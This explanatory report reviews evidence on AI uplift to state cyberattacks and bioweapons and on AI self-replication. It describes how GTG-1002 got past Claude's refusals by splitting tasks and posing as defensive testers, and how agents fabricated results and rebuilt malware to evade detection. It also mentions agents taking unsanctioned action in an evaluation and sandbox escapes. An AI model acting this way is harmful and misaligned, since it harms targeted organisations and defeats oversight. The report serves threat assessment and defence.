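# AI in state cyber and biological attack, and AI systems that copy themselves: the evidence for 2025 to 2028

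## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants can write software, search the internet and operate a computer. These abilities are also useful to people who attack computer networks or build weapons, and they are the basis for three claims about 2025 to 2028. The first is that AI will make states markedly better at cyberattack. The second is that it will help states build biological weapons. The third is that AI systems will become able to copy themselves from machine to machine without human help.

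In this report, a state actor is a government body, or a group working for one, that carries out an attack or runs a weapons programme. State actors were breaking into foreign networks long before they had AI, so the cyber claim is that AI makes them better at it. That could mean that a hacking unit runs more operations with the same staff, finishes each one sooner, or gets into targets it previously couldn't. Each of these needs its own evidence, because attacks can become faster without reaching harder targets.

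The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin deliberately released to cause disease, death or incapacitation. Two kinds of AI could help to make one. General-purpose models can explain procedures and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, trained on biological data, predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Most public debate has been about whether such help would let an amateur or a terrorist group succeed. A state programme would already have laboratories, staff and money, so the question is whether AI would help it make a weapon sooner, or a more harmful one, than its scientists could on their own.

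The dates come from forecasts that appeared in 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) placed a good AI hacker in late 2025 and, in January 2027, a model that might survive and replicate if it escaped. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). Axios reported in *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) that security specialists had been warning that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. As of December 2026, nearly half of the window has passed, and most of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be checked.

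### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. In a neural network, the weights are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, and training adjusts them to improve the outputs. The weights are stored as a file, which matters for security because anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

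The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch how customers use the model and close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that nobody monitors what it does on a private machine. A state that wants to work unobserved can download an open-weight model or train its own. It can also try to steal a closed model, which is a case of exfiltration. Exfiltration means moving data out of the system that holds it, and in this report the data is usually a model's weights.

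A model on its own only produces output such as text. The harness is the software that turns that output into action. It gives the model a goal and a set of tools, runs any command in the model's reply and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. Many harnesses also store notes, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. By building better harnesses, outside testers have reportedly gotten some models to show more hacking skill than pre-release tests had found. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a low score may reflect a poor harness.

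*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. A copied file that never starts up does not count. An agent can meet this definition even if its operator gave it the password to the second machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to break into the machine before copying its weights and harness there and getting the copy running. Much of the disagreement about whether AI "can self-replicate" arises because people use different definitions, some requiring a break-in and others not.

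Ordinary malicious software has long been able to copy itself. A worm, for example, spreads from computer to computer on its own, usually by methods its programmer built in. An AI agent could in principle examine each new machine and work out a new way in. But it is also much larger than a conventional worm, since the weights of a capable model can fill a hundred gigabytes or more, and it needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed.

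### An intrusion from start to finish

Attackers get into computers through people, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password, or through flaws in software. An exploit is a method or program that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists because the software's maker does not yet know of it. Zero-days are valuable because they work even against careful owners. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability. The NCSC explains that attackers then depend on finding systems whose owners have not installed the update.

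An exploit is only one part of an operation. The whole sequence, from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage, is called the intrusion chain. Suppose a country's intelligence service wants to know the lowest price that a gas company in a neighbouring country will accept in contract talks. It targets the company's legal department, because the lawyers will have the draft contract. It then carries out reconnaissance, listing the company's staff and internet-facing systems. One of these systems, a server for remote working, runs old software with a known flaw, so the service prepares an exploit for it. (If the company had kept everything up to date, the service would have needed a zero-day or an employee it could trick.) The exploit gives the hackers control of a single unimportant machine. They secure their foothold so that a restart does not remove their access, and then gain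 wider permissions. They move through the internal network until they reach the server that holds the contracts. Finally, they copy the documents out slowly enough to avoid setting off an alarm, and they may stay in the network to read the next draft. Sabotage would follow much the same course up to the last stage.

The case has seven stages, and each one adds a chance of failure. If an agent completed each stage nine times in ten, and a failure at any stage ended the operation, it would complete all seven in about 48 per cent of attempts (0.9⁷). At 99 per cent per stage, the figure would be 93 per cent. In real operations an attacker can often retry a failed stage, but a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the later stages. Either way, an AI system that is good at one stage, such as writing the exploit, may still be far from able to run a whole operation.

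### Why the claims belong together

All three claims depend to some degree on agents that can finish long technical tasks, which requires keeping track of what they have done, noticing when a step has failed, and finding another way. Under the stricter definition, cyberattack and self-replication overlap almost completely. An agent that breaks into a server to copy itself goes through most of the intrusion chain, then installs its own weights on the server instead of stealing documents. Agents that get better at hacking therefore get closer to self-replication almost automatically.

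Progress on computer tasks carries over only partly to biology. Agents can search the literature, operate biological design tools and control some laboratory equipment, and this work also requires them to complete long tasks. But someone must still obtain the materials and do physical work that software cannot do.

States could also cause AI systems to self-replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish people deliberately releasing an AI worm from an agent replicating on its own initiative. They argue that state-aligned groups have reasons to want such a worm, including collecting intelligence, evading sanctions and keeping hold of a compromised network while its owners try to clear it. A state could also lose control of an autonomous cyber agent built for its own operations, for example if the agent spread beyond its target network. Such an accident could lead to rogue replication, meaning self-replication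 by agents that no one controls and that obtain their own money or computing power, even if the AI system had not set out to escape.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that AI gives an actor compared with the same actor without it. If a hacker uses AI to write a program that they could have written unaided in an hour, AI has taken part in the attack, but the uplift is at most an hour of saved time. In an uplift study, researchers give some people an AI model and others a baseline such as ordinary internet access, and compare how well the two groups do.

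The relative size of a gain from AI depends on where the actor starts. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's success rate at some task from 1% to 5%, and a skilled team's from 80% to 84%. Both gain four percentage points, which makes the novice five times as likely to succeed and the team only 5% more likely. The team remains by far the greater danger, because the novice still fails nearly every time.

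Success per attempt is also a poor measure of how much AI helps an organisation that runs many operations. A unit that mounts ten operations a year and succeeds in eight could use AI to mount thirty at the same success rate, and break into 24 targets. A test of success on single tasks would show no uplift.

AI has less room to improve the tasks that intelligence agencies already do well. China had kept access to large parts of America's critical infrastructure for years, as Axios noted, and state hackers generally had the upper hand without AI. But the NCSC judged that in the near term only highly capable states, with the necessary investment, training data and expertise, could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, while novices would gain "from a low base". Skill may therefore reduce an actor's need for AI while increasing what the actor can do with it, and it is not obvious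 in advance which effect is larger.

In biology, too, experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or mainly lets novices attempt things that were beyond them. Much of what separates novices from trained people is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. An AI model that supplied some of it could help an amateur a lot but a state laboratory very little, because the laboratory's staff already have it.

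Uplift for attackers does not necessarily mean more damage, because defenders also use AI and can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is how likely it is to try. An experiment in which researchers instruct an agent to copy itself measures capability, but not whether the agent would ever do so without being told to. A model that tries to copy itself in a contrived scenario and fails has shown some propensity but little capability.

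When a state uses AI for cyberattacks or weapons work, people supply the intention, and the model's relevant propensity is its readiness to refuse. Refusals can obstruct a customer of a closed model, but they are a weaker obstacle for a state that holds the weights, because further training can remove them. For these two claims, the useful measurement is therefore what a model can do with its safeguards off.

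For self-replication, the importance of the system's own propensity to copy itself depends on who starts the process. If a government releases the system, propensity hardly matters so long as the system obeys. If nobody asked for copies, the claim depends on propensity as much as capability, and also on opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the deployment environment as a separate condition for loss of control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that is able and inclined to copy itself may still fail if it has no network connection.

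Propensity is harder to measure than capability. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Capability scores are also misleading if a model deliberately does badly.

### Kinds of evidence

Some kinds of evidence resemble what is being claimed more closely than others. Question tests resemble it least. In these tests, researchers might ask a model why a laboratory procedure went wrong and compare its answers with those of experts. This measures knowledge, and a model will score too high if the questions were in its training data.

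Simulated tasks come closer to a real attack because the agent has to act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of hacking contest, the agent must get past the defences of a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can stage more of the intrusion chain. Most cyber tests still examine isolated skills, and a test network without active defenders is easier to attack than one with them.

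An end-to-end experiment has the agent attempt the whole sequence in one run, so an early mistake can make later steps fail. Researchers still choose the conditions. Air and colleagues built their own vulnerable web applications, each with a single flaw, and left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real target might have. Such an experiment can show that the whole sequence is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

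Controlled trials are the best way to measure uplift because they directly compare people randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Law and safety rule out a trial with an actual weapon, so participants perform a harmless substitute task, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Trials of state actors are unlikely, because an intelligence agency would probably not let outsiders withhold AI from half its staff and publish the results.

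Recorded incidents are the strongest evidence that something has happened in the world, but they are much weaker evidence that AI caused it. A rise in reported attacks may come from AI or from better detection, so a trial can be better evidence that AI made the difference. Incident records can also be incomplete, because operations that nobody notices go unreported and states often classify information about their use of AI.

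The age of a result also matters, and it matters more for failures than for successes. If a model from early 2025 completed a task, the task is still possible under the same conditions, but a failure by that model is only weak evidence about what a model from late 2026 can do.

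## How well do AI agents attack computer systems in tests?

By mid-2026, the best AI agents could take over a small simulated company network without help and find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. The evidence comes from short hacking puzzles, searches for flaws in real programs, and multi-stage attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. These test different skills, and the best model on one kind of test may not stand out on another.

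### Short tasks

Success in a capture-the-flag puzzle is easy to check, because the agent either produces the hidden text or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 short hacking tasks. They cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the difficulty of 70 of them. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 experts with more than ten.

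Such puzzles leave out most of what makes a real attack hard. Each one tests a skill in isolation, and the agent can assume that there is a flaw to find. It also doesn't need to avoid detection. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised the puzzles for their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring.

Scores have nevertheless risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and at 50% by late 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and initially released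 only to selected partners.

AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could handle at that success rate was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) left open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

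The test suite was by then too easy to settle the question. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). AISI keeps this limit low so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth task every time, and success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

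The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. The three estimates are close, but they share a method, and its main weakness is that solving puzzles for twelve hours differs from working for twelve hours inside somebody else's network, where a mistake can end the operation.

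### Flaws in real software

A puzzle contains a flaw that its designer planted, but an agent looking for zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in real software may search without anyone knowing whether one exists. The search therefore tests whether a model can find something that was not in its training data. Success can mean a crash that a checking tool confirms, a report that the software's maintainers accept, or a working exploit. Each standard is harder to meet than the one before, since many real flaws are of little use to an attacker. The agent still has advantages that an intruder may lack, because it often has the source code and can experiment on its own copy of the program for as long as its budget lasts.

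*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The agents worked on isolated machines, each concentrating on a different file, and in almost all cases needed no human help after the initial request. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

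The greatest change was in turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic had tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models searched about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the severity of any crash they caused on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets, and Opus 4.6 on none. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps the customers of a cloud data centre separate from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it.

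Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws used in the first experiment, so the result is less impressive as a test of finding flaws. It is still just as relevant to attacks because, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, known vulnerabilities cause a large share of real harm, and the fix itself shows attackers where to look. If a model builds exploits quickly, owners have less time to install the update, even if the model never finds a zero-day.

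Outsiders could check little of this at first. When Anthropic published its results, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and the company withheld details of the rest. It hired security contractors to review 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated from this sample that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of serious ones. But it sends the flaws that look most severe for human review first, so the sample may not represent the rest.

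Later evidence from software maintainers was mixed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a specialist in testing companies' defences, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos, more than it had fixed in the previous 15 months. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one low-severity flaw. The program's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the publicity around the model a marketing stunt. The essay suggests instead that cURL may have had few flaws left to find, because it does much less than a browser and had already been searched many times by people and AI tools.

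Anthropic's later models improved on these results, apparently by smaller steps. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* described the next version, Mythos 5, as making modest gains on cyber benchmarks. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a summary of Anthropic's launch data by the software company Box, reports that Mythos 5 had a success rate of 88.4% on the Firefox evaluation and scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws. Fable 5, the version for general use, scored zero on both. Anthropic built the two versions from the same underlying model, so Fable 5's zeros reflect its safeguards, not what the model could do without them.

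In its system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.2, which followed on 9 November, was better still at finding vulnerabilities, according to company results reported in Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Access has widened somewhat since April, and Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial security work to apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

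### Can small models find the same flaws?

The security company AISLE argued in April 2026 that cheap open-weight models could do much of the same work as Mythos. If such models could do the same work, restricting access to Mythos would do little to keep these skills from a hostile state. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, contends that the system around a model matters more than the model. Both AISLE and Anthropic have a commercial interest in that question, because AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws and Anthropic sells models.

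In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or inexpensive models the code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted it, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model explained it completely, while another did so in part. Fort acknowledges that these tests did not show that open models could discover the flaws and build exploits for them from start to finish.

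AISLE set a much easier task than Anthropic did. Its researchers selected the relevant function, a short section of a program that does one job, and explained what it was for. For OpenBSD, they also pointed the models to the operation that contained the problem.

Semgrep, which also has a commercial interest because it sells code-scanning tools, measured how much it helps models to be pointed at the right code. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs per model, first with the whole file and then with only the flawed function. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was correct and included a substantial part of the explanation. For the FreeBSD flaw, the finding had to include a specific detail of how the flaw works. For the OpenBSD flaw, it had to include at least two of the flaw's three conditions.

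| Model | FreeBSD: whole file | FreeBSD: function only | OpenBSD: whole file | OpenBSD: function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Two of the three models failed almost every time until they were shown only the relevant function, and then they succeeded almost every time. Gemini recognised the FreeBSD problem in all eight runs where it saw only the function, but missed a detail required to count as a success in the table. Semgrep concluded that models need "extremely revealing hints" to find these flaws. That seems too harsh given its own results, because isolating the function was often enough.

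Eight runs is also far fewer than the thousand or so that Anthropic did on OpenBSD, so older models might have found the flaws with more runs. Software can also do some of the work of directing a model to the relevant code. A third security company, Vidoc, used a workflow that divides code into chunks before a model reviews it. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models achieved only partial results on two other programs.

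Examining every piece of a program separately also produces false alarms. Fort ran six models three times each on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair. They found the flaw in the original code every time, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Even a model that wrongly flagged only 5% of sound functions would produce about 500 false alarms in one scan of a program with 10,000 functions, and a person or other software would have to sort through them.

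AISLE's work on cURL is better evidence for Fort's argument than his test of small models. In reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort wrote that after Mythos had found a single flaw in cURL and Stenberg had fixed it, AISLE's system found six more that were listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. A good harness can evidently find flaws that a stronger model misses. But AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the cURL result does not show that small models are enough.

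Building exploits seems to depend more on the model. AISLE asked its models to reason about exploits but not to build any. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. According to the same essay, Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 with one or two, though GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run. Rankings also vary with the type of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 set-ups at finding where a website fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. An open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run, although Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others.

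In its July 2026 results, AISI, which has no product to sell, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four to seven months across all its tests, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump in performance made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly impeded the testing.

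### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's main cyber range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent begins with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the agent could break in from outside. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

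In the April 2026 evaluation, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, because two equally good models could differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

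A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A model can therefore improve noticeably between versions that share a name.

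In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 30% of attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the arithmetic helps explain how agents can go from finishing no attempts to finishing most of them within months.

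More computing also improves performance, which was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI expected further gains beyond that. At July 2026 prices, a run of this size costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which is little for an intelligence agency. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

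### From a range to a defended network

Tests on ranges have shown that an agent can link dozens of steps into one attack, which puzzles cannot show. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges had no defenders watching the network, none of the defensive software that companies often install, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

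The missing penalty matters because an agent on the range can try something noisy, fail and try again, using up only tokens. Suppose an agent finishes a 32-step attack in 60% of attempts when nobody is watching. If each step carried a 2% chance that defenders would notice and shut it out, its success rate would fall to about 31%. With a 10% chance per step, it would fall to about 2%. These detection rates are invented, but they show how little we can learn from tests on an undefended range about how an agent would do on a defended network.

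The results also don't show that agents would fail against active defenders. The agents had no reason to avoid detection, so the tests didn't measure how well they could do it, and an agent that knew about the defenders might choose different steps. AISI says it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to test this.

Tests on real systems offer some further evidence. AISI tried several frontier models on a staging copy of one of its own systems, which had the same defences as the live version, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Finding a weakness is still easier than exploiting it without being noticed. (During a separate AISI evaluation in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.)

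A state hacking unit would not need an agent that could compromise a defended network alone. Its staff could gain initial access, choose routes less likely to be detected, and take over when the agent got stuck, leaving it the steps it performs reliably. An agent that stalls halfway through a simulated attack in tests could still save the unit many hours of work.

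## What have state-backed hackers done with AI so far?

State-backed hackers have used AI in real operations since at least 2025, mostly to speed up work that people still direct. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese campaign that is the best-documented case of a state group handing most of an operation to an AI agent, and one of the earliest. A year later, Google reported attacks that ran with no human supervision, though it did not tie them to a government. Almost everything the public knows about these operations comes from companies that sell AI or security services, and each sees only part of what happens.

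### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company found over the next ten days. Hackers had used the agent to try to break into roughly thirty organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it, but its announcement did not give the evidence for this.

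People chose the targets and built the harness. To get around Claude's training to refuse such work, they split the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, picked out the most valuable databases, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. It collected passwords, used them to get further in, copied out private data and sorted it by intelligence value. It also wrote up the stolen passwords and the systems it had examined, for use in later operations.

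At several points the agent reported back to its operators and got further instructions. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign and that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The model sometimes reported passwords it had made up or presented public information as stolen secrets, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

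The percentage is hard to interpret because the announcement does not explain how Anthropic calculated it. An agent that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the activity in almost any operation, even if people make most of the important decisions. Choosing which thirty organisations to attack is a tiny share of that activity, but it may have mattered more than anything Claude did.

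Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign had been and how much the automation had helped. Dan Goodin collected several objections for the technology site Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the hackers had got so much useful work out of models that frustrate everyone else with refusals and fabrications. Goodin added that the hackers relied on freely available tools that defenders could already detect, and that few of the attacks succeeded. Another security researcher, Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had targeted them.

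Anthropic's account partly answers Tentler, since the company explains how the hackers got past the refusals and acknowledges the fabrications, but it does not answer Beaumont. The day after publication, the company also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". That is still faster than a person can type, but hundreds of times slower than the company first claimed.

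Outsiders can't settle how much the agent did alone, because only Anthropic has the records of what the hackers asked for and what Claude did. AISI's later tests make extensive automation more plausible, since by April 2026 an agent could finish a simulated 32-step attack without help, but that was a newer model on an undefended network. The objection about results is now the stronger one. A few break-ins out of thirty attempts would be useful to a spy agency, but nobody knows how many the same hackers would have managed without Claude.

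### Assistance more than automation

A week before Anthropic's announcement, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described AI-enabled malware in live operations, including tools that changed their behaviour while running. According to Axios, Google had also seen Russian military hackers use AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations.

The next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, covered the last quarter of 2025 and found that AI had made hackers more productive at reconnaissance, tricking people and writing malware. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* describes fairly mundane uses. One North Korean group used Google's Gemini model to gather information about jobs and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies. Another used it several days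 a week for technical support, and had it write new malware code when an operation got stuck. An Iranian group used it to research its targets. Groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all used it to produce fake articles and personas for influence campaigns.

Google found no state group using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, as GTG-1002 had done with Claude. CyberScoop took this as a sign that hackers might still be struggling with automation. It could also mean that the groups most interested in automation were using other models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop that spies may not want speed and scale if their operations become easier to detect. He expected AI to help smaller criminal groups more than states on average.

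By May 2026, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale". That month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, and on Gemini and research by Google's threat intelligence group. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that the group found significant interest among hackers linked to China and North Korea in using AI to find flaws and develop exploits. The tracker's most striking case, however, involved a cybercriminal. Larsen writes in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the team had for the first time identified a zero-day exploit in use that it believed someone had developed with AI's help.

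### A Russian-aligned spy and several imitators

Anthropic's next major disclosure, on 10 September 2026, covered misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) summarises four cyber operations, only one of which Anthropic connected to a state.

In that operation, someone using the handle "JackPoterz" attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations across Ukraine and Europe. The targets included military intelligence bodies, diplomats and people connected to US foreign policy. The hacker copied whole mailboxes from makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. Working out the system's design took several more days and revealed details of an unannounced product. Victims with less connection to the war included a government agency in North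 Africa, which lost more than 300,000 national identity records, and hotel Wi-Fi suppliers, which the hacker used to reach guests.

AI agents monitored whether security products were flagging the hacker's malware, and when one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products stopped detecting it. This happened in a real operation, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no security products to avoid. Otto's summary gives no figure for how often the rebuilt malware worked.

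Anthropic cautiously described the activity as aligned with Russian state espionage and as matching behaviour linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Such a resemblance is weaker evidence than identifying an officer or tracing a payment. The choice of targets partly supports the attribution, because few criminals would have a use for the mail of Ukrainian military intelligence, though they could sell 300,000 identity records.

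The other three operations show why the skill of an attack is no longer much help in deciding who was behind it:

- Two undergraduates at a Chinese university ran an automated search for flaws around the clock, in which a lead agent divided the work among others. One line of work, on the software inside network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Otto's account gives no sign that they worked for the government.
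- Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters group took more than 2,100 cloud access tokens, which work much like passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- A lone hacktivist went after European political parties, running the AI on other people's stolen access keys.

Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was behind it, because each of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The company stressed that it had picked its most notable cases, so they can't show how common such operations are.

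Google's autumn reporting on criminals supports the same conclusion. CyberInsider describes a financially motivated hacker who used several cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

### North Korea's faster routine

The most detailed account of a single country is Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, which found that North Korea's hacking groups were using more AI, though to varying degrees. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft placed each group on a four-stage scale, from "emerging" to "operationalized". Three groups had reached the top stage, meaning they use AI throughout their workflow, and none remained at the bottom.

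One of the three, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet, spent five days in June posing as recruiters for an invented blockchain company, then did the same with two more. Each company had its own websites and social media profiles. In August and September, another group, Onyx Sleet, produced more than 100 documents as bait for particular targets. Microsoft inferred that AI had written them because the files' timestamps showed that dozens were created within minutes.

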